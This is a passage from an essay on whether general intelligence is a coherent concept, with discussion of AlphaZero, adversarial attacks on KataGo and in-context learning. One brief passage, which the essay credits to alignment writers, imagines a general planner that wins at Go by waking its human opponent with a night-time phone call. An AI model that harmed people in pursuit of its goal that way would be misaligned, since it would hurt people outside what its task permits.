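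The most damaging objection is that the students had usually had a lesson or a reading on the topic before they began practising, so their starting level includes whatever they learned from it. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, compares two students who have just seen a new kind of problem explained. One is right 75 per cent of the time straight away and reaches 80 per cent after three or four questions. The other starts at 55 per cent and needs 13 questions to get there. The model gives the second student a slightly higher learning rate (about 0.09, against about 0.08), although most people would say that the first learned faster if the two knew equally little before the explanation.

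Skycak, a mathematics teacher, thinks that students differ greatly in how much they generalise from an explanation. He describes a boy who got the top mark in a calculus exam after about 400 practice problems, while a class that did about 4,000 averaged 3.6 out of 5. But the boy was one exceptional pupil, and Skycak had talked mathematics with him every week for three years before the calculus began, so he and the class did not start with the same preparation. Still, Koedinger and colleagues' records can't separate what students knew before the lesson from what they learned from it, which a test before the lesson would help to do.

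Skycak also claims that learners at the 75th percentile improve twice as fast as those at the 25th, measured in log odds. That ratio looks too high. Learners typically improved by 0.09 log odds per attempt, and the typical gap between the two percentiles was 0.018, which makes the faster learners only about 1.2 times as fast.

But the size of the gap depends on which attempts the calculation includes. Hansol Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original result. They then kept only each learner's first ten attempts at each skill, in the 20 datasets where this was feasible. The estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent. In nine datasets they could also fit short and long runs of practice separately, and the spread in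 learning rates was larger in the short runs in all nine.

One likely reason is that learning slows as people approach mastery. A straight line fitted to someone's first ten attempts will be steeper than one fitted to her first 300, so comparing the two partly measures how long people kept practising. Software that lets students stop once they have mastered a skill adds to this distortion, because fast learners then contribute fewer attempts. Lee and colleagues do not conclude that people learn at very different speeds. Their short runs are no more accurate than the full data. The replication with 15,000 students does not settle the question either, because it used the same model on the same kind of records.

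Koedinger limits the finding to well-designed practice. He expects learning rates to differ more when students work with paper and pencil, where some are better at checking their work and finding help. The rates already differed more in the language datasets, which depended heavily on memory. *The Role of Prior Knowledge and Intelligence in Gaining from a Training* suggests that intelligence matters little to learning when people can apply a familiar procedure, and more when they have to reorganise what they know.

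Even a small difference in speed could add up. If one person needs seven attempts to learn each new skill and another needs eight, then after 8,400 attempts the first has mastered 1,200 skills and the second 1,050. The regularity therefore does not refute the idea that intelligence is speed of learning, but it makes it risky to infer that speed from what people can do, because someone with a head start looks just like a fast learner. Measuring intelligence in Chollet's sense requires knowing what the learner knew and could do before the first lesson, as well as before the first exercise.

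### Differences among people and between species

If Koedinger and colleagues are right that people learn at almost exactly the same speed, this would not weaken Premise 1, since everyone could have the same capacity to learn. But that shared capacity would then produce no differences in test scores, and so no correlations between scores.

For this reason, the alignment writers who compare humans with chimpanzees give *g* only a minor place in their case. They accept it as some evidence, since without general intelligence there would probably be no *g*. But *g* describes how people differ from one another, and whatever separates people from apes may hardly vary among people. Nearly every pupil in Spearman's classes could speak, for instance, so the ability to speak explained almost none of the differences in their marks, although none of them could have taken the exams without it. The same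 writers use flight as an analogy. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane needs to know how birds stay in the air, and would get little help from a score comparing how well different pigeons fly.

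## The dispute over whether human intelligence is general

The comparisons with apes and among pupils concern premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that almost all intellectual tasks are within an AGI's reach, and people find it believable largely because humans seem able to learn almost anything. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then about to leave Meta, denied that they can, saying on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our impression of being general is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length. Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, made his case more fully.

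### Chess by human standards

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans as a species are bad at chess, and that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest player of all time, is good only by human standards. Carlsen shows how far a human can adapt to chess, but computer programs play far better than he does, and such programs are no longer particularly difficult to write. We overlook how badly humans play because we compare people with other people. In a talk reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun remarked that the problems we can imagine are only the ones we can imagine. If there is a kind of problem that no human mind can grasp, nobody will count it among the problems humans fail to solve.

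Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are specialised animals that adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to do and poorly outside it. They accuse their opponents of circular reasoning, in defining generality as whatever humans can do and then finding that humans are general.

But Carlsen's losses to computers show only that he cannot play chess better than a specialised tool, not that he failed to learn it, and none of the five premises requires him to beat such a tool. LeCun's own explanation of the losses also weakens the example. He says that people lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those, and so on. If a program examines a million positions a second, a person with pencil and paper who needed a minute for each position would take almost two years, without sleep, to do one second of the program's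 work. So if LeCun is right about why people lose, they could in principle play chess at that standard, but it would take them far too long.

The claim about evolution is harder to assess. Hassabis replied that it is amazing people with brains "evolved for hunter gathering" invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. If the range of tasks that humans evolved to address includes designing airliners, it is very wide. Goldfeder and colleagues offer no way to find the limits of that range except by seeing what people manage to learn, and this method is as circular as the definition they criticise.

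Some animals echolocate far better than people, but people built sonar. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* makes a similar point about the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface of the sea. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed. These achievements count if the question is what a general learner could be applied to, because such a learner can build tools, but not if the question is what a brain can do unaided.

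### Running a program and finding one

Hassabis accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but held that a general system's architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". A task is computable if some program can carry it out. He also described brains and the large models behind today's AI as "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program that any other computer can run.

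Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and add that even if brains are, their finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of the possible problems. LeCun has illustrated this with vision. If an image reaches the brain as a million on-or-off signals, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A rule for sorting them puts each image into one of two classes, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules, and the visual cortex can compute almost none of them.

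This count is correct, but it applies to every physical machine. Even with only 300 signals, a machine that could store any possible rule would need 2^300 bits of memory, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The share of all rules is practically zero for Carlsen, Deep Blue and the most powerful computer anyone could ever build. The supplement is right that human intelligence is not universal but is still far more general than Deep Blue's. The share of all rules is of little use here because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

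Hassabis's position also has a difficulty. A universal Turing machine can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the right program from the data. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, proved that no learner can always do this. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data, as Hassabis does.

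A second program can defeat any such predictor by computing its next prediction and writing the opposite digit. Suppose the predictor starts with 0 and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw. The second program writes 1. The predictor then predicts another 1, so the program writes 0, then 1, then 0, and the predictor is wrong every time. A child would notice that the digits alternate, but a predictor that detects this pattern will fail on some other sequence constructed in the same way. All these sequences are computable, since a program wrote them. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because the second program can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to choose.

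If a brain is approximately a Turing machine, as Hassabis thinks, the proof applies to it too, so his claim is false if he meant it literally. But the exceptions may not matter much. Each predictor fails on a sequence made specially for it, which some other predictor learns easily. To make such a sequence for a person, an opponent would need a perfect simulation of her brain, and few people would call beating that opponent at guessing coins an intellectual task.

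Legg's second result relates the range of sequences a predictor can learn to the predictor's own length. He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor and a short instruction to write the opposite of each digit it predicts, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to *n* must therefore be about *n* bits long or longer. Legg also described one of roughly that length. It runs all the programs of up to *n* bits side by side and predicts the next digit using one that has matched the sequence so far. With *n* at 300, there are again more programs than atoms in the observable universe.

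No short program can therefore learn everything, but a short program can learn a great deal. Legg points out that a very simple predictor can learn any sequence that endlessly repeats the same block of digits, even if the block is a million random digits long, which makes the sequence very complex. How many tasks a simple learner can master depends on how many contain the kinds of pattern it is built to detect.

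### No free lunch, with three customers

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which *The Relativity of AGI* used to argue against unlimited reach. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 paper, but Cullen Schaffer in 1994 and Wolpert in 1996 had already proved the version about learning from examples. Under that version, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems.

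Suppose the accountant has to predict whether each of three customers will pay on time. There are eight possible sets of answers, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no, and the theorem treats them as equally likely. She sees the first two customers pay on time. That leaves two equally likely sets, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no, so whichever prediction she makes about the third customer is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true whatever the first two customers did, so a sensible rule, a silly rule and a tossed coin all score 50 per cent on average.

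The result depends entirely on the assumption that all eight sets are equally likely, which amounts to assuming that somebody tossed a coin for each customer. Under that assumption, if 999 out of 1,000 customers had paid on time, the accountant would still have no idea about the last one. Similarly, someone who had only ever driven blue cars could not predict which way a red one would go when she turned the wheel.

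Goldblum and colleagues show that real data differ measurably from coin tosses. They use the same notion of complexity as Legg, usually called Kolmogorov complexity. Almost all random sequences are incompressible, and at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Yet the researchers used trained neural networks to greatly compress the answers in most of the real datasets they tried.

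Goldblum and colleagues also tested networks designed for photographs on tables of data, such as records of airline delays. They arranged the entries as pixels, which produced images with no meaningful shapes. The networks still learned enough for them to calculate a guaranteed limit on the networks' errors with new cases, and this guarantee accounted for most of the networks' actual performance. GPT-3 also gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and so did untrained language models with random parameters. The researchers conclude that real problems and neural networks share a tendency towards simplicity, which lets one kind of model learn in many domains.

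These experiments do not show that a network built for photographs is the best choice for airline delays. People also collected the datasets because they expected to find patterns in them, so the datasets are not a random sample of what a mind might want to learn. But this bias matters less for premise 4, because people choose their intellectual tasks in much the same way.

People often infer from the theorem that an expert must pick a suitable algorithm for each new problem. Goldblum and colleagues dispute this too. A program can try many algorithms, check each on data it has held back, and keep the best. They found that this loses little accuracy even when the program tries a large number of algorithms. Since the whole procedure is one program, it counts as a single learner.

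No-free-lunch theorems rule out an AGI that learns better than every other system on every conceivable task, but premise 4 does not imply that an AGI would do so. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a different version, in which every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly. This version comes closer to limiting the range of tasks an AGI could learn, but it does not show that anyone would want the task done.

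### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They leave "useful" undefined, but say that economic value or general agreement might serve as the criterion.

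They take their argument that limited resources favour the specialist to its extreme. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. They find the same trade-off in living things, since a species that copes with many environments is seldom ideally suited to any of them. Even planning, which is a large part of what people mean by being able to "do anything", can require an impossible amount of computation in the worst case. A system restricted to certain environments and goals can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases.

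The argument about energy is convincing against a system that must be ready for every task at once, but a learner does not have to divide its efforts in advance. The accountant doesn't study Portuguese sales tax until the branch in Portugal needs her, and what she learned from payroll may make it easier to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues in effect accept this when they say that SAI avoids the feasibility problem by requiring only that a system can adapt to tasks. If a finite system can adapt to any task that humans can do, finite resources are no objection to premise 4.

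SAI would have a wider reach than Klotz's argument requires. Its proponents mainly reject the idea that one undivided system should do everything. They write that the AI that "folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry", and they expect systems with many specialised parts. LeCun and Manyika (2026) similarly describe the models that work well for proteins as "really specialized", though they report a hope that more generic ones will come. This disagreement is about how to build a widely applicable system, and a collection of specialised systems could have a very wide reach if something in it could produce new ones.

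Much of the rest of the dispute is about words. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes LeCun as saying that machines will eventually surpass humans "in all domains where humans are intelligent". The post observes that most people would call such a machine an AGI, and that a reasonable view close to LeCun's would only object to the term. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun argued that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training, which is close to what Klotz means by general intelligence.

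### A formula for universal intelligence

The "universal intelligence" that Hassabis wanted to keep separate has an exact definition. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a market or a game of chess against a particular opponent. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. The weight is about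 one in a thousand if that program is 10 bits long and about one in a million if it is 20.

This weighting removes the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Because simple environments count for more, an agent that looks for simple patterns can do better on average than one that ignores them. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter also acknowledged practical obstacles to a test.

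Goldfeder and colleagues object that no finite system could have strong ability in all computable environments. That is true, but it only rules out scores near the maximum, and the formula can still rank two imperfect agents. They also object that the formula measures ability but not adaptability. This seems only partly fair, because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so in most environments it must learn how the environment works to earn much reward.

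A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. For any two computers, the difference is at most a fixed number of bits, which can be ignored for many purposes. But in this formula, 10 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. One could choose a reference computer on which the single digit 0 starts a game of chess against an opponent that Deep Blue always beats and people never beat. All other programs begin with ten 1s and then continue as they would on an ordinary computer. Chess then has a weight of one half, while all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. Deep Blue therefore scores at least 0.5, and no human scores more than about 0.001.

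Such a computer is perverse, but the formula allows it. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved more generally that any agent a computer could run will score near the top of the scale with one choice of reference machine and near the bottom with another. Someone must therefore decide which environments count as simple before using the formula, so it cannot neutrally settle whether humans are general, or whether an AGI would be.

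### Tasks beyond any mind's reach

Some tasks are computable but still out of reach for every mind that could exist. A hash function turns a string of digits into a short code, called a hash. Calculating the hash takes a fraction of a second, but if the function is secure, the only way to recover the string is to try one string after another. Suppose someone records the results of 200 coin tosses and publishes their hash. A computer that tried a billion billion strings every second would need, on average, more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe to find the right one.

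If the person who tossed the coin had stored the results in a trivial program, that program could give the answer at once, while a superintelligent AI would have to get hold of the program or persuade the person to tell. The example assumes that the hash function is secure. Mathematicians have not proved this for any hash function, but much of modern computer security makes the same assumption.

With unlimited time, a machine could find the string by trying every possible one, so the task meets Hassabis's condition of "given enough time". But if "enough" can mean any amount, we learn almost nothing about what a system will ever do from the claim that it can do a task. For premise 4 to be informative, the time, memory and data must at least be amounts that could exist.

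Secure codes also show a gap in Goldblum and colleagues' reply. A short program with a short secret key can produce digits that look exactly like coin tosses to anyone without the key. These digits have low Kolmogorov complexity, yet no feasible learner can predict them. Real tasks must therefore have patterns that a learner can find, as well as ones that are simple to state.

### Almost any intellectual task

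No general intelligence could learn every computable task. Legg's proof shows this even for a learner with unlimited resources, and the hash example shows how much further real limits reduce what a mind can do. Klotz's argument needs only the claim that an AGI could learn almost any task that people call intellectual, such as chess, which people do learn. Tasks based on hashes of coin tosses or sequences designed to defeat one particular predictor are poor counterexamples to that claim, since hardly anyone would call them intellectual.

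This removes an objection to premise 4 without showing that the premise is true. The human evidence for it is also weaker than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish the wide range of things an average educated person can do from humanity's ability to produce a specialist in any given field. Almost by definition, somebody has learned each intellectual task that people now perform, but Carlsen learned chess, other people learned topology or Hittite, and nobody has learned them all. We do not know how much of this is due to lack of time and how much to some people being unable to learn what others did. If time is the only limit, a machine that learns as people do but has more time could learn all of these tasks. But if people's capacities differ in kind, a machine modelled on any one person would be unable to learn some of them, and an AGI would need a combination of abilities that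 no one person has ever had.

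## AlphaZero: one learning method, many separate players

A person who learns chess and then topology uses the same brain for both, but software can use a separate program for each skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, is a learning method that produced three superhuman programs, one each for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). None of them could play the other two games. The method therefore supports premise 1, that some capacity helps its owner acquire many skills, although every program it produced was narrow.

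### Learning by self-play

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero starts with only the rules and learns by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes its two main parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability. It also estimates the result as a number from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

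The search uses these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations. It runs simulations, each of which follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. Each simulation favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, and have been tried few times. The network evaluates the new position, and the search averages that value into its estimates for the moves that led there. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move.

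Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 40 per cent and a pawn move 10 per cent. The search discovers that the knight soon gets trapped, so it spends only 200 of its 800 simulations on the knight and 480 on the pawn. The resulting shares, 25 and 60 per cent, are usually a better guide than the network's first guess. After the game, the training program adjusts the network's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to these shares and its estimate closer to the actual result. For each position, it tries to reduce this quantity:

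loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty for large parameters

Here z is the result and v is the network's estimate of it, while π(a) is the share of the search spent on move a and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. If the network estimated 0.2 in a game the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. A better network improves the next search, which then provides better targets for the network.

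AlphaZero began with random moves and repeated this cycle for 44 million games of chess (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

### What the three games shared

AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration and the schedule for making the parameter adjustments smaller. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, so its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, got eight training examples from each position. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward, and AlphaZero didn't use this method in any of the three games, even Go.

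But Silver and colleagues trained a new network for each game, starting from random parameters. They also had to describe each game in a form the network could use. The network receives a position as a stack of grids the size of the board. In chess, for example, one grid shows the player's pawns and another shows whether castling is still legal. The table shows how much these descriptions differed between games, along with the training times and match results published in 2018.

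| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids describing a position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can represent | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaZero's result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% | won 61% |

People had tuned the champion programs Stockfish and Elmo for one game each. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. AlphaZero's learning method was general, but each network was a specialist that used all its capacity on one game. The result is therefore consistent with Goldfeder and colleagues' view that the specialist normally does better.

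The short training times are also a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors (TPUs) generated the games. Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, told Scientific American that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

### Less for engineers to supply

Later methods needed less preparation for each task. AlphaZero's search requires rules that give the exact position after each move, and few problems outside games come with such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own substitute for them. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a set of numbers. A second part uses those numbers and a proposed action to predict the next set of numbers and any immediate reward. A third part estimates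 the best move and the eventual result. The numbers need not describe the board in any way a person would recognise, as long as they lead to good predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned 57 Atari video games. Its median score on the Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers, with random play counted as zero. It trained on 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that reused old experience needed only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and its median was about seven times the human score. Engineers still had to provide the game itself, which supplied the score and the legal moves in the current position. They also used different settings for the two kinds of game, including 50 simulations per move for Atari and 800 for board games.

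DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, removed most of this tuning. It too learns a model of its surroundings and practises on sequences of events that the model predicts. With one fixed configuration, it learned more than 150 tasks, including robot control, Atari and Minecraft, and generally did better than methods designed for each kind of task. In Minecraft it learned, without human examples, to obtain diamonds, which requires making a long series of tools. The researchers had made this easier by making blocks quicker to break. Like AlphaZero, DreamerV3 was trained separately for each task.

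People designed the learning rules in all these methods, including the formula for AlphaZero's loss. In another 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, including AlphaZero's lead researcher David Silver, had a machine discover the rule. A population of agents learned games using a rule that was itself a neural network, and an outer training process adjusted the rule so that the agents earned more reward. The rule discovered using 57 Atari games outperformed all existing rules on those games, including MuZero's. It also outperformed several leading methods on games that were not used to discover it. A second rule, discovered using 103 games and other environments, worked more widely.

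This is evidence that a machine can improve a capacity to acquire skills, as well as the skills themselves. But people chose the environments and designed the process that searched for the rule, and an agent that uses the rule still starts each new game with no skill at it.

### The method, the network and the engineers

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* recommends judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. Whether AlphaZero is general by this standard depends on which part of it is judged. The trained chess network fails the test. Its parameters do not change during a match, and it cannot take in a shogi position, because it expects 119 input grids and a shogi position is encoded as 362.

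The algorithm does much better. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggest that it could master any game of perfect information, where nothing is hidden from the players. This would exclude poker but include a huge number of games that nobody has invented yet. They also concede that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly.

The engineers contributed little to each game compared with the decades of work behind Stockfish. They encoded the board and the moves, supplied the rules and set a maximum length for games. But this was easy because a board game has short, exact rules and an undisputed winner. For AlphaZero to learn how to settle a client's dispute with the tax office, somebody would have to write a program that simulates the tax office and scores the outcome, which is probably harder than learning to settle the dispute. So the capacity to acquire skills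 lies mainly in the algorithm, but only for tasks that people can turn into something like a game.

Premises 1 and 2 of Klotz's argument can therefore be true of a method without premise 3 being true of any system. AlphaZero is something like a factory for tax programs, while the argument is about something like the accountant, who can build on what she has already learned. Learning chess did not help AlphaZero learn shogi.

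### Winning by telephone

The alignment writers who compare humans with chimpanzees describe another way for a program to beat Lee Sedol at Go, which is to telephone him in the middle of the night so that he plays worse the next day. AlphaGo could not have found this plan, because its plans consisted only of legal Go moves and it could not learn about anything else.

A general planner trying to produce a winning position on a real board would have far more options, because that position depends on many things besides the moves, such as the opponent's sleep, the computers running the program and the journey to the match. To find the plan of waking its opponent by telephone, the planner would have to learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It would need all of these facts, so knowing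 about telephones would not help if it knew nothing about sleep.

More self-play would not have taught AlphaGo any of this, because games of Go contain no information about sleep. Even MuZero, which learns how its environment works, can learn only about what that environment contains. A general planner would therefore need wider experience, a better learning method, and some means of making the call.

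### Rings of stones

The programs' skill at Go also had gaps. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat it. That program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, could query KataGo's network about any position, and used about 14 per cent as much computation in training as KataGo had.

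The attacker won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until it is too late to save the ring, often until the move before the capture.

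Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the strategy from records of these games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he could win even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur, though *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts Pelrine himself at about sixth dan, comparable to an international master in chess.

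KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in the discussion of that post. A player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it, so a program must count those points. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The network may therefore pass a running total along the connected stones, and in a ring the total could go round and count the same points again. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network in a better method.

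Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the part of this explanation about the network's design. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, and found that ring attacks beat it too. The rarity of rings remains a plausible explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that chooses moves exactly as the program does may never exploit its mistakes.

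*Beyond the Board* also reports tests of two kinds of extra training. KataGo's developers had begun starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings, and the program soon stopped losing to the original attacker. But a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations, though only 27 per cent at 65,536. Another won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations.

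The other defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The resulting program could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender, still won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations. The defences made attacks harder when KataGo searched more, and KataGo quickly learned to defend against any one fixed attack. But it failed to learn the general idea of a ring from thousands of examples. According to Tseng and colleagues, people can easily explain the defence to novices.

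### AlphaStar's 60,000 years

A person who lost to this trick would probably try something different in the next game, whereas KataGo stays the same until its developers retrain it. Some critics conclude that programs like this have "frozen" skills, and that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience. Their main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that in 2019 reached Grandmaster, the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar studied human games, then practised against versions of itself for 60,000 years of playing time, by the critics' estimate. Their generous estimate for a human professional is 23 years, based on 16 hours of practice a day from birth to the age of 35. On these figures, the human learned over 2,500 times faster.

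The division is correct, but the ratio varies greatly with what one counts. DeepMind reported in January 2019 that each agent in an earlier version, which had already beaten two professionals, had experienced up to 200 years of play. The 60,000 years therefore looks like a total for the many agents that trained together. A single agent's 200 years is about nine times the human's 23, though this ratio understates the training involved, because each agent learned from opponents that also had to be trained. Twenty-three years is also far too high a figure for the human's practice. If a professional needs 10,000 hours, or 1.14 years of continuous play, the ratio is about 175 for a single agent and over 50,000 for the total. People do learn StarCraft from much less play than AlphaStar needed, but these figures don't show how much less.

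The critics also suggest that a human would win a match of 100 games spread over a month, because AlphaStar would not adapt. Some top players think its results levelled off in Grandmaster because the same few opponents played it repeatedly and learned its habits. This is anecdotal, and AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, which would have made it harder to study. Pelrine's wins at Go are better evidence that people can exploit a program that does not learn between games.

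### Learning with fixed parameters

Frozen parameters do not always prevent learning, however. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) practised in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. It moved objects to reach a goal, under rules that changed from task to task and that it often had to discover by experiment. One rule might turn a ball and a cube into a pyramid when they touched. The agent had several attempts at each task and remembered what had happened in earlier ones. No fixed routine could solve such varied tasks, so training favoured networks that used early attempts to find out how the current task worked.

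The researchers then fixed the parameters and tested the agent on 1,000 tasks that it had not trained on. Its scores rose from one attempt to the next. On 30 further hand-designed tasks, it improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players did. The trained network could itself learn, which AlphaZero's players could not. The agent uses its memory much as a language model uses new material in its input.

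Its reach is still small, because every task involves the same kinds of object and goal in the same simulated world, and nothing suggests that it could learn chess or bookkeeping. It also needed billions of steps of practice before it could learn new tasks in minutes. Human players brought years of experience with real objects to the same tasks. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a comparison between the system and the human players has to count both kinds of experience, because nearly all of their preparation came before the minutes they spent on the new task.

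## Language models that learn from a grammar book

Like the Adaptive Agent, language models can learn new tasks without changing their parameters, but they can do so from written material on almost any subject. This makes them better candidates for the system premise 3 requires, a single one that can acquire many skills. An employer would also want such a system to keep what it learns, as the accountant does.

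An early test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Very little Kalamang is online, so a model can hardly have learned it in training. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models also had a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test.

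A person who did not know Kalamang studied the same materials and took the same test. Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations with chrF, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. The whole book was too long for the models of the time, but in 2024 Google gave all of it to Gemini 1.5 and reported that the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as the person.

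The human comparison is weak, though. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences, and that the human learner may have learned from those sentences while taking the test. In Google's study, the same learner, who was not fluent, also rated the model's translations and their own.

### Learning from the input alone

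A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The prediction depends on the text in its input and on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training has set. Suppose a clerk types in some file names from the Portuguese branch:

Lisbon, March: LI-03; Porto, June: PO-06; Braga, October:

A good model will continue with BR-10. The rule was never stated, and the model's parameters have not changed. It learned the pattern while processing the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. If the clerk opens a new conversation and types only "Braga, October", the model has no way to determine the code.

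A developer who wanted the model to learn the code permanently could fine-tune it, which means changing its parameters through further training. She would give it many file names and have a program adjust the parameters, as in AlphaZero's training, to make the right answers more probable. Afterwards the model could name the files without any examples in its input, though the changes might also damage something it had learned earlier.

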